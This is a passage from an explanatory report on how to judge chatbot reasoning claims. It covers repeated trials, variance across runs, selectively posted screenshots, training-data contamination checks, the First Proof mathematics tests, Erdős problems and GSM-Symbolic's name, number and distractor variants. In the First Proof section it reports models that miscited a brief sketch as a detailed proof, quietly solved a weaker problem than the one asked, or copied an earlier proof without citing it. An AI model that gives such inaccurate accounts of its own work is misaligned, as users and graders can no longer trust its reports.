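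Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, which scored seven out of ten, was about as reliable as the average person. But the interval for that score runs from 35% to 93%, so GPT-5 could be much better or much worse. The article says that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, although by its own scores the number is 46. It describes people as having "two buttons and no time to think", so haste may explain many of their wrong answers.

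### One question repeated is still one question

Ten right answers to the car wash question don't show whether the chatbot would get a different question right. Whether they favour the reasoner over the pattern-matcher depends on how the pattern-matcher in the first example gets its 70% success rate. If it has a 70% chance on every attempt, ten successes in a row favour the reasoner by (0.9 / 0.7)¹⁰, or about 12 to 1. But if it has a stock answer that fits 70% of such questions and gives it every time, it has a 70% chance of getting all ten right, while a reasoner that slips on one attempt in ten has only a 35% chance. The perfect score then favours the pattern-matcher by 2 to 1, because repeating a stock answer is more consistent than working the answer out each time.

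Claude Opus 4.6 was one of five models that answered the car wash question correctly all ten times in Opper's survey, but it did much worse on related questions. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that each contain an obstacle that should be obvious from common sense, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up an electric car at a petrol station. Opus 4.6 pointed out the obstacle and declined to go along with the plan in 44.5% of them. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did so in 54.8%. Nobody could have predicted the 44.5% from ten correct answers to one question, though it is not the rate to expect in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept the questions that a strong model got wrong and rewrote those that were too easy for it.

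Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose someone asks *M* questions *N* times each and averages the results to estimate how well a model does on questions of that kind. In slightly simplified notation, the variance of the estimate is

(τ² + v/N) / M.

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rate from question to question, and *v* is the average variance of a single attempt at a given question. Adding questions shrinks both terms, while adding repeats shrinks only the second.

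To see what this means in practice, suppose a model's success rates average 50% across questions, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Then τ² is 0.09 and *v* works out at 0.16. Someone who can afford 100 attempts could spend them in several ways:

| How the 100 attempts are spent | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| One question, 100 times | 30 percentage points |
| Ten questions, 10 times each | 10 percentage points |
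| 100 questions, once each | 5 percentage points |

In real measurements, the choice of questions can matter even more compared with the variation between runs. *Many Steps into One* (2026) describes a test of the small model Qwen3-8B on questions made from 60 templates. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point across three repeated runs, but the uncertainty from the choice of templates was 9 to 10 points in either direction.

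So repeating a question is the right way to test a claim about that one question, such as "this chatbot can't solve the car wash riddle". For a claim about reasoning in general, most of the effort should go into asking different questions. The formula also assumes that the questions are a random sample of their kind, and Milletarì and Kundu stress that extra attempts cannot make up for an unrepresentative selection.

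### How much test scores move between runs

Scores on whole tests also depend on luck, especially when the tests are short. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small open models on three mathematics tests 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the sampling. Scores varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points. They varied most on two tests with only 30 and 40 questions, where a single answer is worth about 3 points.

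Settings that papers often don't report also affected the scores. Changing the temperature moved them by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which controls how many of the less probable tokens the model may pick from, moved them by up to 8 points, as did running the tests on different computers. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several published methods for improving one small model, most of the gains were no larger than this variation. They recommend at least ten runs for short tests.

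Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee repeatable answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test of one small reasoning model at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size (the number of requests a computer handles together). The model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied, with a standard deviation of up to 9%. Computers round numbers slightly differently in different set-ups, and a reasoning model's two most probable tokens are often almost tied. A tiny rounding difference can therefore change which token comes first, and the rest of the output depends on that token. The variation almost disappeared when the computers used more precise numbers.

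Scores on longer tests are steadier because lucky and unlucky answers tend to cancel out. On sets of about 300 questions, *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports standard deviations of mostly 2 points or less across five runs. Close rankings can still flip. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) repeated each test 30 times. On questions that require combining several facts, OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of paired runs, so a single run of each model would have missed its lead about one time in eight. Setting three newer models to think harder did not reliably make their scores higher or steadier.

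Repetition itself accounted for only about 1% of the variation in Potatmitis and colleagues' data. Differences between questions, between models, and in which questions suited each model accounted for far more. About a quarter remained unexplained.

Longer tasks leave more room for chance, because an early difference can send the model down another path. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested programs built on three models in several configurations, running each configuration ten times on 500 software repairs. Within a configuration, the success rates of the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even at temperature 0.

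One of these programs solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once (pass@5) but only 15.5% all five times (pass^5). If its chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 would have been 0.5%. The program must therefore have solved some tasks reliably and failed others almost every time. Choosing which attempt to show for each task could make its success rate look like anything from 15.5% to 52.9%.

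### Which conversations people post

On social media many people try the same question, and readers see only the results that somebody thought worth sharing. Suppose a chatbot solves a riddle 5% of the time and 100 people try it once each. The chance that at least one of them gets a success to post is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

If 100 people each try the riddle once and someone posts a success, the post is almost no evidence of whether the chatbot solves the riddle 50% of the time or 5% of the time. At least one success is practically certain at 50% and has a 99.4% chance at 5%, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.006. One person can also get a success to post by retrying, since 14 attempts at a 5% success rate give a better than even chance of at least one.

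The same calculation applies to failures. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and 100 people each ask it a question, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of them gets a wrong answer. If 100,000 people ask a question that it gets wrong once in 10,000 tries, at least one wrong answer is almost certain. A popular chatbot will therefore keep producing embarrassing screenshots even if it becomes very reliable.

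Mathematicians have met this problem with the questions that Paul Erdős left behind, many of which are still open. The mathematician Terence Tao has written that people have little reason to report an AI tool's failed attempt at an open problem, and that such reports spread less widely than successes. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven have tried to count the failures in a database, which showed that AI had succeeded in 1% to 2% of recorded attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. The figure dates from the time of GPT-5.2 and is no guide to current models, but it shows that the posted successes were far from typical.

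Tao also told Wong in *The Edge of Mathematics* that one crowd badly wants AI success stories and an "equal and opposite crowd" wants to dismiss all progress. Each crowd can find real screenshots to support its view.

Anyone who posts a demonstration can deal with much of the problem of luck and selection by saying how many attempts they made. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who tested whether GPT-3 could recognise nonsense questions, stated that the published examples were all the ones run with that prompt. Readers can also repeat the question themselves and count only the new answers, since the posted answer is the reason they are looking at the question. This removes the luck of the original answer, but the question itself was still selected. If people share a riddle because chatbots get it wrong, even an accurate success rate on it will make chatbots look worse than they are on ordinary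 riddles.

### What a single case can establish

A single genuine conversation proves that a chatbot can produce a given output. This is enough to refute a claim that the chatbot never makes a certain mistake or can never give a certain answer.

People often go further and quote Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who was experimenting with GPT-3 poetry in 2020 and told other users that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, reproduced the remark that July. Gwern explained that when GPT-3 seemed unable to do something, a different prompt or different settings nearly always worked. The maxim is a useful warning against declaring an ability absent after one bad answer, but both of its claims need qualifying.

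A right answer shows knowledge only if luck is an unlikely explanation. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, gave a small model 8,192 attempts at each of a set of probability problems, and it got every problem right at least once. But the problems had only 30 different answers among them. Picking from those 30 at random gives a 97% chance of getting any given problem right within 100 attempts.

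Dragoi and colleagues suggest counting a problem as solved only if the model gets it right in some minimum share of attempts. On five kinds of mathematics problem, one model passed 14.9% of problems when the minimum was 20% of attempts, but only 1.1% when it was 80%. A version with further training passed 33.6% and 23.3%, so it reliably solved a much larger share of the problems it could solve at least some of the time.

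Luck is a poor explanation for a long answer that has to be right in every part. GPT-5.2 Pro solved Erdős problem 281 with a proof, and random guessing would practically never produce a valid one. One such success is strong evidence against luck even if hundreds of failures went unreported, though a low success rate still matters to anyone who wants to use the model. A more likely alternative than luck is that the model drew on an existing proof. Tao found its proof "rather different" from earlier ones, but The Decoder notes that the earlier proofs may still have influenced it.

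Repeated failures can't prove that a chatbot will never succeed, but they can set an upper bound on its success rate. After 0 successes in 100 attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for that rate ends at about 4%. This is enough to reject a claim that the chatbot can do the task reliably with that prompt and those settings.

A different prompt might still work, as Gwern argued and as Jo's results with Claude confirm. But people who search for a working prompt can also mistake a lucky answer for success. If a chatbot guessed at random on a two-option question, trying 20 prompts once each would produce about ten right answers. Anyone who finds a prompt this way needs to test it again with new attempts, preferably on a question they didn't use in the search.

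## Checking whether the model has seen the problem

A chatbot that answers one question correctly every time may have memorised the answer from its training data. A tester can look for signs of this contamination, or avoid it by using a problem too new or too private for the developers to have collected.

### Searching for the problem

The easiest check is to search the web for a distinctive phrase from the problem in quotation marks, and then for its key words without the names and numerals, such as "bus passengers third get off half get off". If a page with the same problem is older than the model's training cutoff, the date after which its developers collected no more text, the model may have learned the answer from it. The page doesn't prove that it did, since no developer trains on the whole web.

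A web search that finds no copy of the problem is weak evidence that the model hasn't seen it. Companies seldom publish the training data of commercial models, and the data can include books and licensed archives that search engines don't cover. A search for the exact English wording will also miss paraphrases and translations.

It helps to search again after reading the chatbot's answer, because the main idea in the answer may have been published even if the question was not. The mathematician Tamara Kolda wrote a question about speeding up a large calculation for First Proof, a test of AI on unpublished mathematics. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), the best AI solution was more efficient than Kolda's own. Kolda then searched for "subsampled kronecker product matvec", a technical description of the calculation, and found the main idea of the solution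 in a 2016 paper.

### Asking the model to finish the problem

Language models predict how a text continues, so a model that has memorised a problem can often complete it from the opening. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this to test Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and, for comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1. They gave each model the first part of a problem, had it pick the most probable token at every step, and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word.

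One problem in MATH-500, a public set of competition questions, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B was given only those words and produced the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, then solved it correctly. Llama completed it as a different question about divisors.

The table gives the share of problems that two models of similar size completed exactly after reading the first 60% of the text.

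| Set of problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500 problems) | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 20% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math (272) | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version (100) | 0% | 0% |

AIME is a yearly American school competition, and Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, between the two exams in the table. The Qwen model completed 6 of the 30 problems from the earlier exam and none from the later one. It also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. That result is hard to explain without memorization, because the first 60% of a problem often doesn't include the question.

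A tester needs a comparison like this because competition problems often end in stock phrases, which makes some endings easy to guess. When Wu and colleagues showed the models the first 80% of each problem's text, Qwen completed the rest for 5 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 and Llama for 3, although both models came out before that exam. Showing less of each problem makes lucky completions rarer, and running the same test on problems newer than the model shows how many to expect.

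The contamination had already misled researchers. Several groups had found that further training improved Qwen's score on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, which suggested that almost any training could bring out reasoning ability the model already had. The same training did little or nothing for Llama. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards gave steady gains. They conclude that the random rewards had mainly made Qwen better at retrieving memorised answers.

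But a model that has memorised half a test may still be able to solve many of its problems without recalling the answers. When trained with correct rewards, Qwen improved more than Llama on the new arithmetic problems, and Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that Qwen was the stronger of the two at mathematics.

A model that fails to complete a problem may still have seen it in training. It may have learned the problem from a paraphrase or a translation, or memorized the answer without the exact wording. The test works best on a model that only continues text. A chatbot is further trained to reply to the user, so if someone pastes half a problem into ChatGPT, the reply may just be a request for the other half.

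### Asking for the answer with no working

Another check is to switch off thinking mode and ask for the final answer alone. If a problem needs more steps than a model can manage in a single pass, an immediate correct answer suggests that the model memorized the result.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, measured how often models answer correctly without writing out any reasoning. They gave 250 school word problems, in 11 languages, to three models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. They forced an immediate answer by closing the reasoning trace before the model had written anything in it. About 20% of single attempts were still right in languages such as English, French and Chinese. On much harder competition problems, right answers without written reasoning were rare.

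They then tested whether the instant successes came from memory. They took the problems that a model had got right at least once in ten instant attempts and changed one number in each so that the old answer should no longer be correct. The largest model still gave the old answer to 32% of the changed English problems when it had to reply at once, and to 20% when it could write out its reasoning. These figures overstate memorisation, because about a tenth of the changes left the answer the same. So memory seems to explain some of the instant answers, while the rest came from quick calculation inside the network.

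An instant "9" to the bus problem is therefore weak evidence of memorisation, since the problem needs only a few operations on small numbers. An instant right answer to a problem with twenty operations and a six-digit result would be much stronger evidence. The test can also miss memorisation, because a model may be able to reproduce a learned solution from the beginning but not skip to the final answer. It requires an API or a setting that turns thinking off, since a model in an app may think briefly without showing it.

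### Comparing old problems with new ones

If contamination inflates a model's score, the score should drop on similar problems that appeared after the training cutoff. But it can be hard to tell whether the new problems are similar enough. Suppose a model solves 80% of the old problems and 65% of the new ones. An older model, trained before either set existed, solves 50% and 42%. The older model's results suggest that the new set is about 8 points harder, so contamination may account for roughly 7 points of the newer model's 15-point drop. People's scores on the two sets can also be used to estimate the difference in difficulty.

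The sets must also be large. With 30 problems in each, the standard error of the difference between 80% and 65% is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 30) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points, so a drop of 15 points could easily be chance. With 1,000 problems in each, the standard error is only 2 points.

School competitions supply new problems every year, with human results for comparison. *MathArena* (2025) describes a project that tests models on problems from newly held contests. It tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven 2025 competitions, and found substantial progress in mathematics and signs that contamination had inflated scores on older tests.

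Even if a problem was published after a model's stated training cutoff, the model may have seen it or something similar. Developers may go on training the model with newer text, and a chatbot with web search can find pages about an exam the day after it takes place. Competition organizers may also unknowingly reuse an old idea.

### Why a viral puzzle stops being a clean test

The car wash question was a fairly clean test in February 2026, because models finished before then could not have learned the answer from the online discussion of it. Web pages now contain the question, the right answer and an explanation of the trap, and later models may have trained on them. Developers can also deliberately correct a famous failure, and Breunig concluded that Anthropic does this when it trains a new Claude.

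Likelihood ratios show how much the test loses. In the earlier example of a trick question, a reasoner was right 90% of the time and a pattern-matcher 10%, a ratio of 9 to 1. Now suppose the question goes viral, and a later pattern-matcher that has seen the published answer gets it right 85% of the time. The ratio becomes

0.9 / 0.85 ≈ 1.06,

and a right answer raises a 50% probability that the model reasons to only 51%. A wrong answer also becomes weaker evidence. It used to favour the pattern-matcher by 9 to 1, and now it does so by 1.5 to 1.

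To rerun the original test, a tester can put the question to a model snapshot dated before February 2026, with web search off. The result will apply only to that model. Testing a current model requires a new question with the same kind of hidden requirement, or a version of the original changed so that the famous answer is wrong.

### Writing problems the model has not seen

A held-out problem is one kept out of the model's training data, usually because it is new or private. The simplest way to get one is to choose a problem's numbers at random, with a program or dice. Wu and colleagues generated their arithmetic problems this way, combining whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes into calculations of 1 to 20 steps, with 1,000 problems of each length. Random numbers make it very unlikely that the exact problem is in the training data. But a model can still adapt a familiar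 method, so a tester who wants to rule that out must also invent a new problem structure.

GSM1k, from 2024, is an early example of a carefully matched set. Researchers had used GSM8k, a public collection of school word problems, so widely that they suspected models had memorised it. The data company Scale AI had people write more than 1,000 new problems in the same style without help from language models. It compared the two sets by how many people could solve the problems, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were.

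*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) first reported a largest drop in accuracy of 13 percentage points, later revised to 8.0. The revised figure is for Yi-6B-Chat, which solved 43.7% of the GSM8k problems and 35.7% of the new, unpublished ones. A version of Mistral 7B trained for mathematics fell from 82.6% to 75.4%. Some of its success on GSM8k may have come from memory, but it also solved three quarters of the unpublished problems. Both are small, early models, and their scores don't show how current models would perform.

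Private problem sets stay useful longer because nobody publishes the problems. Abouzaid and colleagues describe FrontierMath, a private set of several hundred research-level questions whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI funded it and has access to some of the problems and solutions, while the research group Epoch AI has all the solutions. Outsiders can't inspect most of the questions, so they have to trust that the problems are sound and that a company with access doesn't train on them.

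Even asking a private question can expose it. The First Proof organisers turned off the option to share their chats for training, but Google still kept the text for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. Someone writing a private problem should write it without a chatbot's help, turn off data sharing, and save the answer in a dated file before asking a model the question. After posting the problem online, they should stop using it to test new models.

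Companies also retire tests. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, came out in August 2024, and developers reported scores on it for most new models. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that OpenAI dropped it after 18 months because of leaks into training data and flaws in the tests that score the repairs. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

### First Proof: unpublished mathematics

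First Proof is a careful recent attempt to test AI on problems whose answers nobody has published. Mathematicians contribute questions they encountered in their own research and have already solved. It has run three rounds so far, each with ten problems.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | about 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | anyone who wanted to | the organisers | the organisers |
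| Who graded | nobody formally | about 30 experts | about 30 experts |
| Problems solved by at least one system | no official score | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In the February round, 11 mathematicians posted the questions with an encrypted copy of their answers, and released the key about a week later. Anyone could then confirm that the answers had existed when the questions were posted and that nobody had altered them since.

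The secrecy was incomplete because one contributor, Martin Hairer, had at some point posted a short proof sketch on a personal homepage. ChatGPT found the sketch and wrongly cited it as a detailed proof. Other answers show approximate retrieval. Lauren Williams asked about one family of polynomials, and the models often answered for a simpler family covered in an earlier paper. Paul Nelson asked for a single object that works in every case. In some attempts the model constructed a different object for each case, which is much easier and already well known, and it did not always mention that it had solved a weaker problem.

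The open format also made it hard to know who had done the work. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, which introduces a guest post by Kolda, quotes OpenAI's description of its attempts. The company ran its model with "limited human supervision" and sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier. These suggestions raise the same problem as the helpful questioner, but in much more advanced mathematics.

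In the June round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers themselves tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call publicly available models many times and check their output. Each system got one attempt and 24 hours, with no human input. Two or three experts graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. Contributors recorded in advance how hard they thought their problems were and what was new about their proofs.

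Nature called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. But the training data can still contain a very similar problem. Richard Schwartz, who had recently proved a famous conjecture about how short a paper Möbius band can be, contributed a new version that used a different kind of map. He predicted that an AI would have to find its own proof or recognise the published one and translate it, and said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that looked different from the published one.

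Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's earlier proof. Several of the solutions copied its terms and even its labels without citing it. The translation took work because each step had to hold for the new kind of map, but the central idea came from the literature. By contrast, one system solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

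The problems behind these scores were harder for AI than a random sample from mathematicians' daily work would have been. In April, the organisers tested candidate problems on several models, looking for ones without a standard solution or a closely related proof in the literature. They discarded two whose answers followed quickly from published results, and none of the models had solved any of the remaining ten.

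In the October round, ProofCouncil, a harness from an academic team, solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to First Proof (2026). In June, ProofCouncil had solved seven and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro five. ProofCouncil's October run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36. The October round also introduced a penalty for wrong answers, so a system could score higher by leaving a problem unanswered. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the other scores. The harness MerLean solved four. Siege, which Anthropic supplied and which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted only five solutions, three of them correct. Humanize, built on the openly available model Kimi K3, solved none.

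Ten problems with one attempt each give only a rough success rate. For nine successes out of ten, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 55% to nearly 100%. ProofCouncil, Astra and MerLean could also search the web, and the referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. It is therefore not always clear how much a system took from earlier work. But the human solutions were not public, and the contributors were experts who knew the nearby literature. These results are far better evidence of multi-step reasoning than a screenshot of a solved riddle, at least for the strongest systems on problems of this kind.

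### When the answer already existed

An open problem works as a held-out problem only if there is no existing solution for the model to have memorised. The people asking may call a problem open because they don't know that it has been solved.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website, replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. The site had listed the problems as "open" only because Bloom did not know of a published solution. Weil deleted the post. Some of the papers were hard to find, and finding them is useful to mathematicians, but it is a different ability from proving the results.

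In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems. Another AI system, Aristotle, translated them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This check can establish that a proof is correct, but not that it is new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that some of the problems already had solutions. Number 397 had been a question in the 2012 contest that selects China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Others, such as number 728, were open, though minor, and were solved with known methods.

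In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom follow a lecture by Tao in treating contamination as a matter of degree. At one end, the solution is in the training data and the model reproduces it. Towards the other, the model combines known results and techniques in ways that would count as legitimate research if a person did it. Even specialists can find it hard to judge where a given proof falls.

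A rough sign that a model has seen a problem is that its proof closely resembles the human one. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares proofs from five runs of three models with human proofs of the same results. The citations in the AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to those in the human proofs. If the models had just recited the human proofs, their citations should have matched the human ones more closely, though the models could still have shared some other source.

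### Open problems that AI has solved

Some of the problems that AI solved in 2026 were so famous that an earlier solution is very unlikely to have been forgotten. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. The counterexample is a set of explicit formulas, so anyone with algebra software can check that it works. In a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners criticise AI companies for using famous problems as benchmarks but accept that models can now solve major open problems in many fields.

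The clearest case for the question of memory is the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, any method for solving 3-SAT, a standard type of logic problem, needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Many results in computer science depended on it. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation by its AI. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, wrote that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that it came with a proof in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. The model can't have copied OpenAI's refutation, which was released ten days later.

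There was no refutation for either model to retrieve. The training text contains many papers that take the hypothesis for granted, so a program that only repeated what usually follows such a question would have been more likely to defend the hypothesis than to refute it. A valid proof also has to be right at every step, which rules out luck. Kambhampati could still reply that the models assembled the proof from known techniques. They probably did use many, as human mathematicians do, but choosing techniques and fitting them together so that each step follows from the last is multi-step reasoning under this report's working definition.

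Companies choose which problems to announce, so we can't infer a model's success rate from a famous success. Adamczewski and Bloom tried to measure the rate with a fixed list. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. Five AI systems then tried to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none. A system could reason well and still score low on this list, since human mathematicians hadn't solved these problems either. But the scores show that announced breakthroughs are unrepresentative of how a model does on a hard problem with a limited budget.

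Models have done less well on other research tasks than on the proofs. In November 2026 Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six recent models on tasks from its own work. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Part of the reason for the difference may be that in mathematics a computer can reject a bad proof and let the model try again, while few other research tasks offer such a check.

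The refutations are also weak evidence of how reliably a given chatbot answers ordinary questions. Anthropic's came from an internal model, while someone on ChatGPT's free plan gets GPT-6 Luna with whatever settings the product applies. To find out whether GPT-6 Luna can follow passengers on and off a bus, a tester has to write new bus problems and count how many it gets right.

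## Changing names, numbers and wording

The quickest way to write a new problem is to change the names, numbers or wording of an old one and keep the method of solution the same. This is called a surface variation. A chatbot that works out the bus problem should do about as well when the bus becomes a tram or the 18 passengers become 24. If its success rate drops, it may have relied on something that the change removed. But the change may also have made the problem harder or less clear, and most disputes about these tests are about whether it did.

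### Building a template

Researchers produce variations in bulk from a template, which is a problem with blanks and a set of rules for filling them. To build one from the bus problem, start by replacing everything that can change without affecting the method:

*A {vehicle} leaves the {place} with {n} passengers. At the first stop a third of them get off and {m} people get on. At the second stop half of the passengers on board get off. How many are left?*

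Next, write the answer as a formula. After the first stop there are n − n/3 + m people on board, and half of them stay on at the second:

answer = (n − n/3 + m) / 2 = n/3 + m/2.

With the original numbers, 18 and 6, this gives 6 + 3 = 9.

For the formula to give a whole number of passengers, *n* has to be a multiple of 3 and *m* has to be even. If *n* runs from 12 to 30 and *m* from 2 to 10, the arithmetic stays about as easy as before. The vehicle can be a bus, a tram or a coach, and the place can be a depot or a terminus.

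The template should also rule out the shortcut of halving the first number, which gives the right answer whenever *m* equals *n*/3, as in the original. Excluding those pairs leaves 31, with answers from 5 to 14, and a model that uses the shortcut will get all 31 wrong.

A program can now fill in the blanks at random and calculate each answer. Someone should still read a sample of the finished problems, because random numbers can create unrealistic situations, such as a taxi with 27 passengers.

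### What a drop would suggest

Making one kind of change at a time is best because different changes test for different weaknesses. Adding a distractor, a clause that should not affect the answer, tests more than the other changes do because the solver also has to decide whether the new information matters.

| Change | Example | What a drop would suggest | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
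| New names | The bus becomes a tram | The model relied on familiar text | The new words are rare or confusing |
| New numbers | 18 passengers become 24 | The model remembered the answer or used a shortcut | The arithmetic is harder |
| Paraphrase | "A third of them get off" becomes "one passenger in three leaves" | The model relied on particular phrases | The new wording is harder to read or has a second meaning |
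| Distractor | "Four of the passengers are wearing hats" | The model uses every number it sees | The clause could reasonably matter |

### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025), which a group mostly at Apple released in October 2024. The group made templates from 100 of the school word problems in GSM8K and generated 50 variants of each, 5,000 in all. They tested 25 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. Every prompt began with eight worked examples, and the models wrote out their steps.

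For some models, they also changed the names and the numbers separately. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model | Original problems | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 88.6 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| Phi-3 medium | 89 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| Mathstral 7B | 80 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 74.6 |

Changing only the names did not lower the average score of any of these four models. Changing only the numbers lowered it for two, and changing both lowered it for three. GPT-4o's score barely changed, with 95% on the originals and 94.9% on the variants. Later papers often leave out these distinctions. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), for instance, describes the original result as a significant fall in performance when names and numbers change.

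The distractor test had much larger effects. In its most famous problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The kiwis' size shouldn't matter, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

With distractors of this kind, GPT-4o's accuracy on the variants fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. The strongest model, o1-preview, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%, and the small Phi-3 mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and tried to replicate steps from their training data.

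### Was there a drop at all?

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a statistical critique from 2025, says the paper reached millions of people online. The critique accepts the distractor result but disputes much of what the paper concluded from changing names and numbers.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had been struck by how much a model's score varied from one set of 100 variants to the next. Gemma 2 9B, for example, averaged 79.1% with a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points. But if a model has a 79.1% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, luck alone gives its score a standard deviation of

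√(0.791 × 0.209 / 100) ≈ 0.041,

or 4.1 points. The real scores varied less than that, probably because every set used the same 100 templates.

The critique then tested whether each model did worse on the variants than on the originals. It counted a difference as statistically significant if a model equally good at both would show one at least that large by luck less than 5% of the time. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. Groups of seven models from different families gave weak evidence of an overall decline.

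According to the critique, the paper had no proper significance tests. The conference version has some in an appendix, and they show a significant difference for nearly every model. But they treat the score on the 100 original problems as exact, which makes tiny differences look significant. By the same test, o1-mini did significantly *better* on the variants, with an average of 94.5% against 93% on the originals. A score of 93 out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate from about 86% to 97%, so this difference could easily be luck.

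The variants may also have been harder. In one original problem, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. A tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, so the tube holds 14. The template for this problem allows only totals from 100 to 500 and tubes of 85 to 200 balls, so it can't produce the original.

Small models, at least, make more arithmetic mistakes when the numbers are larger. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* used separate tests of addition to estimate that Phi-3.5 mini would get all the sums in Sophie's problem right 82.1% of the time with the paper's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That difference of 4.5 points is most of the 5.9 points the model lost overall. But the estimate comes from only one template, and the same calculation for Llama 3 8B gave a difference of less than one point.

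Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked the whole collection and found that the numbers in the variants were indeed larger. They measured the load of numbers in a problem by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. Sophie's original problem scores

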